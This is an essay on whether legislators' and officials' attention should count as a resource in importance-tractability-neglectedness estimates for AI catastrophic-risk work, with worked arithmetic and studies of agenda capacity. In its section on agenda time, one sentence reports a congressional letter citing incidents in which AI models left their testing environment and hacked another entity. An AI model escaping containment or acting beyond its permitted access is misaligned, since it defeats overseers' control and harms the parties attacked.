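# Does political attention count as a resource in estimates of neglectedness?

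## What neglectedness estimates count, and what political attention is

Neglectedness measures how few resources already go to a problem. Some charitable funders and career advisers use it, along with importance and tractability, to compare problems as different as malaria, factory farming and catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). Importance is how much good solving the problem would do, and tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. People who estimate neglectedness usually add up money and staff. They seldom say how they treat political attention, meaning the notice, time and effort that legislators and officials give to an issue. This omission matters more for AI now than it did in 2023, because politicians talk about the technology much more.

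The framework, often called ITN (importance, tractability and neglectedness), came from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013, according to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the EA Forum. The forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Karnofsky was then working at GiveWell Labs, an offshoot of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* presents a numerical version, which Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out in late 2014. It multiplies the three criteria to give the good done by one extra person or dollar. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers, so the framework now influences career choices as well as grants.

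Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the organisation had used the three criteria from its earliest days and had distributed more than $4 billion. Oehlsen (2024), then the organisation's managing director, describes the criteria in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* as proxies for cost-effectiveness that are useful when a direct estimate is too difficult or too prone to error.

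Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People who work on a problem take the best opportunities first, so those who come later find worse ones. Mass immunisation of children does an enormous amount of good, but 80,000 Hours points out that governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor is unlikely to find a top opportunity there. In Oehlsen's example, a grantmaker working on malaria would begin with the cheapest ways of saving a child's life, such as seasonal preventive medicine at $5 to $6.50 per child per year, and turn to more expensive ones as the cheap ones ran out.

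A problem that receives few resources isn't always a high-value one to work on. Others may have left it alone for a good reason, such as that nobody knows how to make progress on it. Returns may also rise, instead of falling, as more resources go in. According to the EA Forum entry, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness with a broader factor, leverage, to cover that case. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problems, but if political attention makes other spending more effective, the next dollar may buy more than the last one did.

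### What the framework is applied to here

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI systems cause harm on a global scale. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky argued that it should be a philanthropic priority and described two main routes. One is misuse, in which an authoritarian government or a terrorist group uses AI to develop an enormously powerful technology. The other is accident, in which a highly capable system pursues a goal its designers did not intend and nobody can restrain it. Karnofsky put job losses and inequality in a separate class, expecting them to arrive gradually, do less extreme damage and be somewhat less neglected.

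Work against these risks divides roughly into technical research and governance. Technical researchers try to give AI systems safe goals, find out what the systems are doing internally, and test and monitor them. Governance work concerns rules and institutions. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives as examples auditing standards, liability law, whistleblower protection, control over computing power and international treaties. The funder's programme page, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, invited governance proposals in six areas, from law and policy development to threat modelling. Political attention bears on governance work first, because a liability bill cannot get far without a legislator, whereas technical research can progress even if every legislature ignores AI.

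### Two definitions of neglectedness

80,000 Hours defines a problem's neglectedness by how many people or dollars are currently going toward it. It usually counts only direct effort from groups consciously working on the problem. Accidental help from people with other aims counts under tractability instead.

In *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving instead considers whether a cause already receives "adequate attention and resources". The organisation prefers causes that get less attention from others, including donors, businesses and governments. Open Philanthropy's earlier wording singled out "other major philanthropists" and did not mention governments.

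The word "adequate" alone makes a difference, because it brings in need. Coefficient Giving's example is that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about a hundred times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Tuberculosis therefore gets about a twelfth as much funding per death as cancer, and looks badly neglected. By dollars alone it looks well funded, with at least eight times the figure 80,000 Hours gives for spending on efforts against factory farming (under $100 million a year). This difference mostly disappears in the end, because 80,000 Hours scores the size of a problem separately from its neglectedness and tells readers to look at the ratio of the two.

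The word "attention" makes a difference that does not cancel out so easily. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, cites a 2025 count of 1,100, and now puts the number working on major AI risks at a few thousand. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000. By headcount, AI risk is plainly neglected. Someone who applied Coefficient Giving's wording literally would also have to count government attention, which has grown quickly. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In early 2023 there were a handful. A cause can therefore be very neglected by headcount while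 becoming less neglected on a definition that includes attention.

Pandemics are perhaps the clearer case. Covid-19 held the attention of nearly every government. Yet one participant in *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected*, a forum discussion about AI safety, recalled that Congress later rejected a pandemic-prevention bill requested by the Biden administration, because it was still a low priority. The participant also recalled that engineered pandemics remained overlooked. An estimate based on attention would have rated pandemic prevention as crowded when the bill failed.

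I think the two organisations disagree less than their wording suggests, because Coefficient Giving often uses "attention" loosely to mean money and staff.

The cancer comparison uses research budgets to illustrate attention. Oehlsen defines neglectedness by how much attention a problem receives now and is likely to receive later, but measures it by estimating "relevant" spending. In 80,000 Hours' 2014 interview *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection*, Karnofsky said that to judge how crowded a space is, "we ask who's working in it". In 2016 he called AI risk highly neglected, while acknowledging that the media had recently taken it up.

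Older documents from the same organisation do treat politics separately. The 2012 criteria in Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection* include a shortage of other strong philanthropists and, separately, a shortage of "constituents", people who could get the change they need by other means, such as pressing the government. Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* splits crowdedness into separate questions about attention, interest-group funding and philanthropic funding, and places a "window of opportunity" for political change under tractability. A surge of interest in Congress could therefore count against a cause on crowdedness and in its favour on tractability.

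### Salience, agenda time and official staff time

Political attention covers several things, which differ in how scarce they are and how easy they are to count.

Salience is how prominent an issue is in the minds and public statements of politicians and officials. It is easiest to measure in speeches. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that AI's share of substantive speech rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in 2026. Over the same period, the share of that AI debate connected to work, including employment and skills, rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Much of the new salience therefore concerns the economic effects that Karnofsky distinguished from catastrophe. Even politicians who talk about AGI are not necessarily worried about it. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 survey, used AI models to find and score the public statements of every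 member of Congress. Roughly 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, and about a third of those seemed to care mainly about losing a race to China.

Agenda time is the limited time institutions have for business such as hearings, committee sessions, floor debates and ministerial meetings. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a congressional hearing at which Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of an advanced system. An issue can be salient without getting any agenda time. Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a permanent ban on superintelligence, reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), made news without using any committee time. Members who want a hearing may have to ask the leadership for one. In a 2026 letter, Representative Casar's office asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings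 on AI after three incidents in which models from the AI company Anthropic left their testing environment and hacked another entity.

Official staff time is the working hours of public employees assigned to an issue, and it shows up in budgets and headcounts. The bodies that test or regulate the most capable AI models include CAISI in the United States, the AI Security Institute in Britain and the EU AI Office. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes them all as small teams that need outside expertise even to fulfil their basic mandates. A government employee who tests models for dangerous abilities is working on the problem, so a careful headcount on 80,000 Hours' definition would arguably include that employee already, though no headcount would include a senator's speech.

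### Input, enabling condition or outcome

Suppose Congress begins to hold regular hearings on loss of control. A donor might treat this attention as an input, like money or labour, and add it to the resource total. Or the donor might treat it as an enabling condition that makes other spending work, as when a well-drafted bill becomes more useful because a committee wants one. It might also be an outcome of earlier spending. Adding it to the total would then be double counting, because the total already includes the money and staff that produced the hearings.

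Each of these readings has some support in what funders and advocates write. Coefficient Giving's definition, read literally, makes attention an input. Karnofsky's window of opportunity is an enabling condition. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* fits the outcome reading, because its first recommendation is to work on increasing political interest in AI safety by making better arguments and spreading them more widely.

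Whether political attention is an input, an enabling condition or an outcome determines whether a donor or worker should move toward AI governance or away from it when politicians begin to notice the risk. If attention is an input, the field has become more crowded, the next dollar does less, and technical research or another cause may be a better option. If it is an enabling condition, the next dollar spent on governance does more, and waiting risks missing the opportunity because the attention may pass. If it is an outcome, the hearings don't change the total resources, and the donor has to find out whether earlier advocacy caused them and whether further advocacy would bring more. Berger explains that staff at Coefficient Giving now put more weight on importance and neglectedness than on tractability, so attention would affect their decisions more if they counted it under neglectedness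 than under tractability.

Some funders have already moved toward governance. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, directed over $1 million to AI projects in the first half of 2026 because it judged that regulators had gained authority to test models but lacked the means to do it well, and that the institutions involved were politically fragile. *The current bottleneck is political will* urges the field to put more into advocacy during a brief window of attention, though its author discloses an interest, since their think tank does this work. The essay estimates that about 500 people work on AI safety governance, and that only about a fifth of them try to persuade policymakers while the rest do research. If twenty people joined or left the roughly 100 doing advocacy, their number would change by a fifth.

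## The arithmetic of adding attention to money and staff

Twenty more advocates would add less than 1 percent to a field of 3,000 people. The numerical version of the framework measures neglectedness this way, as the proportion by which one more person or dollar increases total resources. Anything an estimator adds to the total therefore lowers the neglectedness estimate, and counting political attention could lower it a great deal.

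80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". It starts from the good done by one extra unit of resources, where a unit might be a dollar or a year of labour, and splits that quantity into three terms:

good done / extra unit = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra unit)

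The share of the problem solved is the denominator of the scale term and the numerator of the tractability term, so it cancels. The proportional increase in resources cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum entry, this leaves good done per extra person or dollar. The neglectedness term is one divided by the resource total, so adding a dollar to $100 million is an increase of one part in 100 million.

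Suppose a field has $100 million a year, and a 1 percent increase in its resources would solve a further 0.1 percent of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 1 percent increase, so it would solve 0.1 percent. An estimator then values legislators' attention at another $100 million and adds it to the field's resources. The total is now $200 million, so the extra $1 million is an increase of only 0.5 percent. If the estimator keeps the old tractability figure, the $1 million appears to solve 0.05 percent of the problem. Its estimated marginal value has halved, although the field itself has not changed.

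The estimator could instead recalculate tractability. A 1 percent increase in resources is now $2 million. If $1 million solves 0.1 percent of the problem, $2 million solves about 0.2 percent, so the tractability figure doubles and the marginal value returns to its original value.

| | Resource total | Increase from $1 million | Share solved per 1 percent increase | Share solved by $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
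| Money only | $100 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Attention added, tractability left alone | $200 million | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Attention added, tractability re-estimated | $200 million | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Halving is sometimes the right answer. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of resources solves the same further share of the problem. If the attention arrived last year and used up good opportunities just as another $100 million of donations would have, the field has doubled and the next dollar does half as much. If the attention was always there, or used up nothing that a donor might have funded, halving is a mistake. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) criticizes effective altruists for often treating a cause's high profile as a reason not to worry about it, as if widespread attention made further effort a waste. In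 terms of the formula, these effective altruists have raised the total without checking whether tractability changed.

Estimators who leave the solvability score unchanged have some excuse, since 80,000 Hours describes it as typically the hardest of the three terms to score. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* sets out a popular shortcut, which is to assume that problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. An estimator who relies on this shortcut has little reason to revisit the score whenever the total changes.

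### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours met a similar difficulty with indirect effort, which is work that helps with a problem by accident and which it leaves out of the total. Only a few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, but much of biomedical research helps by answering related questions or developing better methods. 80,000 Hours thinks this indirect effort probably accounts for most of the progress, but its amount is hard to measure and its usefulness is even harder. Solvability still reflects indirect effort, because a large increase in direct effort solves less of a problem when other groups have already tried the promising approaches.

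An estimator could also include indirect effort in the total, weighted by how well directed it is. 80,000 Hours expects this to give "roughly the same answer", provided that the estimator uses the same measure of effort for neglectedness and solvability. The last row of the table above is an example. A hearing on loss of control looks like direct effort, and a debate about the electricity use of data centres looks at most like indirect effort, but the label matters little if the accounting is consistent.

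The word "roughly" is necessary, partly because 80,000 Hours measures solvability by a doubling of resources rather than a small increase. With logarithmic returns, doubling the $100 million in the example would solve about 7 percent of the problem. Counting attention raises the total to $200 million, so a doubling means $200 million of new money. That takes the money from $100 million to $300 million and solves about 11 percent. Although the facts are the same, the estimate per dollar is a fifth lower.

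A commenter on *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, found a related error in an example about cash transfers. Villagers who already receive $2,000 each would gain 3 units of utility from another $1,000. The formula gives 2.5, which is half of the 5 units they would gain from a doubling to $4,000.

Errors of this size rarely matter to 80,000 Hours' rankings. It scores problems on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a factor of ten. Halving the marginal value lowers a score by 0.6 points, and the drift caused by measuring with doublings lowers it by 0.2. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by 4 points or more, and regards a gap of 3 or less as a close call. Counting attention worth as much as all the money in the field could settle a choice between options that were already close, such as governance work and technical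 research on the same risk, but it would not move AI risk from the top of a list to the bottom.

### What the crowdedness table implies about attention

The $100 million figure for attention was made up, and an estimator would need a way to produce a real one. The closest thing to a published exchange rate is the table 80,000 Hours uses to score crowdedness, which appears in an article by Robert Wiblin that it first published in 2016 and last updated in 2019. A lower score means a more crowded problem.

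| Score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | 1,000 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |

In every row, one full-time worker counts for as much as $100,000 a year or 1,000 active supporters, so a supporter is worth $100 a year.

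80,000 Hours does not add the columns together. It tells readers to use the column with the lowest score, because it expects most of the resources to be there. (Its example gives a score of 4 to a problem with $10 billion and 1,000 staff, which should score 2 by the table.) Using only one column avoids double counting. A budget of $100 million might consist almost entirely of the salaries of 1,000 people, and adding the columns would count them twice. With three columns, using only the largest input can understate the true sum by at most a factor of three, which is just under one point.

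The rule works less well when one input is plentiful but weak. A field with $100 million and 1,000 staff scores 6 on both. If 10 million people also support its work, it scores 4 for supporters, so under the rule the whole field scores 4. It then looks ten times more crowded, even if few of those supporters would ever do anything that a donor might otherwise have paid for.

The table has no column for legislators and officials. If they were counted as supporters, all 535 members of the US Congress could back an issue and it would still fall within the top row, with a score of 12. At $100 each, the 40 members who have publicly discussed loss of control or AGI would add $4,000 to the total. For their attention to be worth $100 million, as in the worked example, each member's attention would have to be worth $2.5 million a year. The second valuation is 25,000 times the first, and the framework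 gives no way to choose between them. Under the lowest-score rule, even the higher valuation would not change the result, because attention worth $100 million gets the same score as the money, and the field still scores 6.

### Four tests for a place in the total

The re-estimate in the worked example also relied on the convenient assumption that a 1 percent increase in the enlarged total would be $2 million in cash. If both inputs increased instead, the 1 percent would be $1 million in money and $1 million worth of extra attention. If the extra attention achieves as much as the money, the two together solve 0.2 percent of the problem, and the formula gives the correct 0.1 percent for $1 million. If the attention achieves nothing, they solve 0.1 percent, and the formula gives 0.05 percent, half the true figure. If it achieves three times as much as the money, they solve 0.4 percent, and the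 formula gives 0.2 percent, twice the true figure.

Suppose a field has M dollars and A units of attention, and the estimator counts each unit of attention as k dollars. Let m be the share of the problem that one more dollar solves, and a the share that one more unit of attention solves. The formula then gives the value of one more dollar as (Mm + Aa) / (M + kA). This equals the true value, m, only when a = km, meaning that one more unit of attention solves k times as much of the problem as one more dollar.

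This condition and the difficulties with the crowdedness table suggest four tests for adding a quantity to the total:

- someone can direct it to the problem;
- it substitutes for money at a roughly stable rate;
- it is not in the total already;
- its units push toward the goal.

Whether people can direct a resource matters because the case for diminishing returns assumes that they take the best opportunities first, which they can do only with resources they control. A donor can move money from malaria to AI, a minister can assign staff, and a committee chair can schedule a hearing. Salience is harder to direct because an accident or a film may raise it. This test is a matter of degree, however. A participant in the discussion of *Against neglectedness* pointed out that if other people picked their projects at random, they would still gradually use up the best ones by chance. A newcomer who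 could spot the best remaining project would then face diminishing returns even though nobody had directed anything.

A stable rate of exchange requires that a = km and that k stay roughly constant. Money and staff come close to meeting this condition, because $100,000 hires roughly one worker. Even so, *Should you still use the ITN framework?* (2022) points out that 80,000 Hours' profile of AI risk expressed tractability in terms of "effort", which covers skilled people as well as money, but neglectedness in dollars, so the units don't cancel. The essay suggests that 80,000 Hours may have avoided dollars under tractability because the field was not very short of money. A rate for attention would be harder to set. A hearing may be worth a great deal in the month when a bill is ready and almost nothing a year earlier, and if attention complements money instead of replacing it, no single rate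 will hold.

The third test rules out double counting, such as adding a hearing to the grant that produced it. Officials' salaries would also be counted twice if they were added to an estimate that already includes public budgets. 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change included such budgets when it listed about $8 billion a year of US government spending among the arguments against working on the issue.

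The requirement that units push toward the goal comes from a footnote in *Against neglectedness*. Some climate activists campaign for nuclear power and others against it, and they are also divided over geoengineering. Even if the two sides cancelled each other out, all their spending would count as resources devoted to climate change and make the problem look less neglected. Attention has the same problem, because a senator who speaks against regulating AI uses as much floor time as one who speaks for it. Subtracting the opposing hours from the supporting hours does not fix this. Sixty hours in favour and forty against would give a net of twenty, despite a hundred hours of debate, and an even split would give zero, which the formula cannot divide by.

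### Objections to the total, and replies

Some critics doubt that the total needs to be calculated so carefully. John Halstead, who worked on an alternative version of the framework at Founders Pledge, argued in 2019 that anyone who knows all three of 80,000 Hours' terms already knows what an extra $1 million would achieve, and so doesn't need to calculate neglectedness separately. He prefers to define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar. Neglectedness is then only one of the factors that determine tractability, along with the level of opposition, the strength of political and economic incentives to solve the problem, and the amount of coordination required.

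On a graph of good done against resources, importance sets the height the curve can reach, the resource total sets the field's position along it, and the remaining factors set its shape. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* likewise treats crowdedness as a position on a curve. Adding attention to the total moves the field to the right, where the curve is usually flatter. But attention might instead make the curve steeper without changing the field's position. Halstead's list does not include attention, but it does include political incentives, which are closely related. An estimator who added attention to the list would not have to assign a dollar value to a hearing.

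Halstead's procedure is to compare problems by the ratio of importance to resources, and then consider the remaining factors as if the problems were equally neglected. Nuclear power, for example, gets much less support than renewable energy, but is arguably less popular at any level of support. The last step is to judge whether such differences are large enough to overturn the initial ranking. A drawback of this procedure is that it gives no overall score.

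Halstead would skip the total where a direct estimate is possible, and cites the economist Lant Pritchett's case for research on growth. Pritchett estimates that the world's economists cost about $300 billion over fifty years, and that China's change of economic strategy produced $14 trillion in additional output. If the economists raised the probability of that change by only 4 percentage points, they returned about $1.90 per dollar, more than the $1.70 or so from a well-studied anti-poverty programme. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how neglected economics was. A donor could assess a campaign for an AI bill in the same way, from its cost, its effect on the bill's chances and the harm the law would prevent. Attention would enter the estimate through its effect on the bill's chances, so the donor wouldn't need to add it to money and staff.

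One reader replied that the separate terms are easier to estimate and check. For technical AI safety, the reader would struggle to say what another $1,000 would achieve, but felt somewhat more confident about how much the field spends and what doubling that would accomplish. Another participant saw no real difference, since both methods require guessing what it would cost to solve the problem. The first reader's argument is reasonable for money, because spending is on record, but much weaker for attention, because both the total and the effect of doubling it would be guesses.

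*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft from October 2025, defends the formula as an application of the chain rule of calculus, a product of three rates of change. The rates can take any shape, so the formula doesn't have to assume diminishing returns. That seems right, but the draft puts the shape of returns into the neglectedness term. 80,000 Hours defines that term as one divided by total resources, so under its definition the shape has to come from tractability. The draft also notes that the terms are not independent, which is a good reason to re-estimate tractability after changing the total.

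*Against neglectedness* criticizes the formula more broadly. If nobody works on a problem, any contribution is an infinite percentage increase, and the formula breaks down. The percentage also depends on both a donor's own contribution and everyone else's, so a larger gift can get a smaller figure. Giving $100 after others have given $100,000 is an increase of 0.1 percent, while giving $200 after others have given $1 million is an increase of 0.02 percent. *Against neglectedness* also argues that the real values of the middle quantities are irrelevant because they cancel, so one could multiply and divide by any other quantity instead.

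Under consistent accounting, adding attention to the total of money and staff doesn't change the final estimate, because higher tractability offsets the lower neglectedness. Adding it changes a decision only when the estimator doesn't adjust tractability, and the changed decision is correct only if attention has used up opportunities as money does.

A long reply under the essay accepted that the terms cancel and said that this was the purpose. It argued that good done per dollar is hard to measure, so the framework is useful if its parts are easier to estimate and compare. Two health programmes, for example, may do similar good but differ greatly in how much more money they can absorb. The reply treated division by zero as a limit of the framework, which covers only additions that are small relative to what a field already has. This answers the charge of irrelevance well, but attention has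 trouble meeting the standard it sets. Including attention does not make anything easier to estimate if two valuations of the same 40 legislators can differ by a factor of 25,000.

Other readers defended neglectedness by arguing that in a crowded field somebody else would probably have done the same work. The essay's author answered that this depends on what share of the people it needs a field already has. A worker is harder to replace in a field with a third of the people it needs than in one with half, even if the first field employs far more people.

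A larger total does not always mean a lower marginal value. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns do not guarantee that neglected causes offer more per dollar, and *A cause can be too neglected* points out that the first money to arrive has to cover set-up costs. Donny Feng thinks most real returns follow an S-shaped curve and gives solar power as an example. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar still supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity. *Against neglectedness* adds problems such as developing a vaccine, where nearly all the good comes with the final step. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve, every hour is worth the same, however many people have already contributed.

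80,000 Hours' reply to the essay is the most relevant to attention, though it was about money and talent. 80,000 Hours suggested combining the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, so that effective resources equal the square root of funding times the square root of talent. With both at 100, effective resources are 100. If funding rises to 400 and talent stays at 100, effective resources rise to 200, and one more worker adds twice as much to them as before. With logarithmic returns, the good done by that worker depends on the amount added relative to the total. Both have doubled, so the extra worker does as much good as before.

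The same formula would apply to money and attention. If both started at 100 and attention rose to 400, the value of the next dollar would not change. If the two were simply added, the total would rise from 200 to 500, which would cut that value by 60 percent if the tractability figure stayed the same.

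## Attention as a scarce input inside government

Estimators count money and staff because a dollar or a working day spent on one problem is no longer available for another. The same is true of political attention, which is the best reason for calling it an input. Herbert Simon made the general argument in a 1971 essay on organisations, writing that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon*, 2015). Taking in information uses up attention, so as information becomes more plentiful, attention runs short and organisations have to ration it. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, lists some of the ways firms do this, such as control systems and incentives. Managers can therefore direct attention within an organisation much as they direct staff.

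In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Jones and Baumgartner applied Simon's idea to the US federal government, using records of hearings, laws, budgets, news coverage and polls since the Second World War. They argue that policymakers seldom lack information. Interest groups, agencies, think tanks and academics supply more than anyone can read, much of it free. On this view, another briefing paper on AI risk adds to a surplus of information in Congress, where the scarce resource is members' time to read it.

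### One decision at a time

A government can handle thousands of issues at once by dividing the labour. The Postal Service delivers the mail whatever the Energy Department is doing, and a congressional committee can study a bill while the rest of the chamber deals with other business. Jones and Baumgartner follow Simon in calling this parallel processing. But presidents, cabinet secretaries and whole chambers decide major questions one at a time, which is serial processing. Committees ease this limit but cannot remove it, because controversial bills need floor debate, even routine votes take time, and leaders have to supervise the people they delegate to.

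The bodies that test AI models can do their daily work without a minister's attention. But a law giving them the power to block a model would need that attention, and ministers would deal with taxes and defence first.

How government responds to a problem depends partly on how many other problems are waiting for attention. Jones and Baumgartner point out that a warning may lead to action when the agenda is fairly empty, while an equally strong one fails when the agenda is full. In the 1950s and 1960s, congressional hearings on the economy did not follow unemployment closely. They suggest this was probably because the Cold War, the Vietnam War and disorder in American cities competed for space on the agenda.

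Putting one issue first has another drawback besides the neglect of the others. Lewallen explains in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (2024) that issues come with advocates and disputes, so a legislature that prioritizes an issue also prioritizes them. Lewallen measured disagreement in committee by the separate "views" that members attach to the committee's report on a bill. These range from minor reservations to statements by much of the minority party. Issues that caused more disagreement when Congress came to decide also had more views attached in committee. Committee chairs contributed to this by taking up contentious issues they had previously avoided, by breaking committee norms, or both.

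The relationship was short-lived, and Lewallen is most confident of it in environmental policy, international affairs, and science and technology. AI fits best in the last category. If AI bills follow the pattern, a floor fight over one of them would make committee work on AI more quarrelsome, and Lewallen thinks such conflict can exclude some groups. Counting the hours spent on AI would not capture this harm.

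### Whether agendas have a fixed capacity

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in an influential model of how social problems rise and fall, argued that each arena of public debate has a finite "carrying capacity", so problems compete to enter it and stay there. If so, attention to AI can leave less for other issues. Hilgartner and Bosk also thought that people attend first to whatever affects them directly and may have little "surplus compassion" left for anything else. On that argument, a recession would tend to make catastrophic risk from AI a lower priority, though it might raise concern about AI and jobs.

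Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, proposed a stricter version, in which the public agenda is zero-sum and one issue gains only the attention that others lose. A television network's evening newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. Even when survey respondents could name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average. Policymakers have the same human limits and face more issues.

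Zhu tested the theory on the three issues that most concerned Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. In Zhu's model, concern about an issue grows when news about it wins over more people than news about competing issues draws away. The data covered 48 weeks and came from 16 national polls, the front page of the New York Times and the evening news on three networks.

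As concern about either the deficit or the war rose, concern about the other fell. Concern about the deficit rose around the government shutdown of October 1990, and concern about the war rose after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached. The recession fit the theory less well, because news about the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters covering those stories, who often speculated about the damage to the economy.

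Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive, but two of those four were not statistically significant. The poll question also favours the theory because it asked for the most important problem facing the country. If each person gives one answer, one issue's share can rise only if another's falls.

Later studies have mostly found competition too. CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*, a note from the research centre that Zhu directs, describes a 2013 study that found issues competing on social media and a 2014 study that added cooperation between them. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020. They found that the public agenda was essentially competitive and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over time. Issues involving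 material concerns were more likely to compete, while those involving postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to reinforce each other. The study probably overstates competition for the same reason as Zhu's, since it used the same kind of question.

Capacity also changes over longer periods. Jones and Baumgartner found that the federal government's capacity for issues rose and then fell in the decades after the war, and they link the fall to conservatives' argument that government had grown too large. Attention is therefore not strictly zero-sum. Within a single session, however, a legislature has a limited number of days, so time given to AI has to come from something else.

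### Displacement within AI policy

Attention to one part of AI policy might take attention away from another. Critics have long worried that talk of existential risks to humanity distracts from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. By then, the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, although its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

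The argument holds only if talk of existential risk causes the neglect. Some critics say such talk feeds hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to the worry. It accepts that some distraction is possible if people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

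Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the worry in three survey experiments, published in PNAS as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through the online survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

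Participants in the three treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening text. One group read only about AI's existential risks, another only about its immediate risks, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be, though not every study used every measure.

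The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not used | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not used | not used | +0.14 |
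| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not used | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not used | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the increase of 0.18 in Study 1 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that looks like distraction, but it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

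These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make members of the public care less about bias or job losses, but they did not test officials. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm as serious, whereas a committee chair with one free hearing slot has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and cites the experiments in support of a general rule, but they are not strong enough evidence that the rule holds for legislative time.

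Parliamentary debate gives a rough measure of politicians' own attention. In the study of 33 parliaments, the share of AI debate connected to work nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026. The study's figures imply that AI debate unconnected to work also grew, from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent of all speech. Work did not displace other AI topics overall, because AI debate as a whole grew at the expense of other subjects. Catastrophic risk could still have lost ground, since the debate unconnected to work includes every other AI topic, from copyright to weapons.

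### Scarce, but not always addable

A legislator's time is scarce, but it may not belong in a field's resource total, because an outside funder neither owns that time nor decides how to use it.

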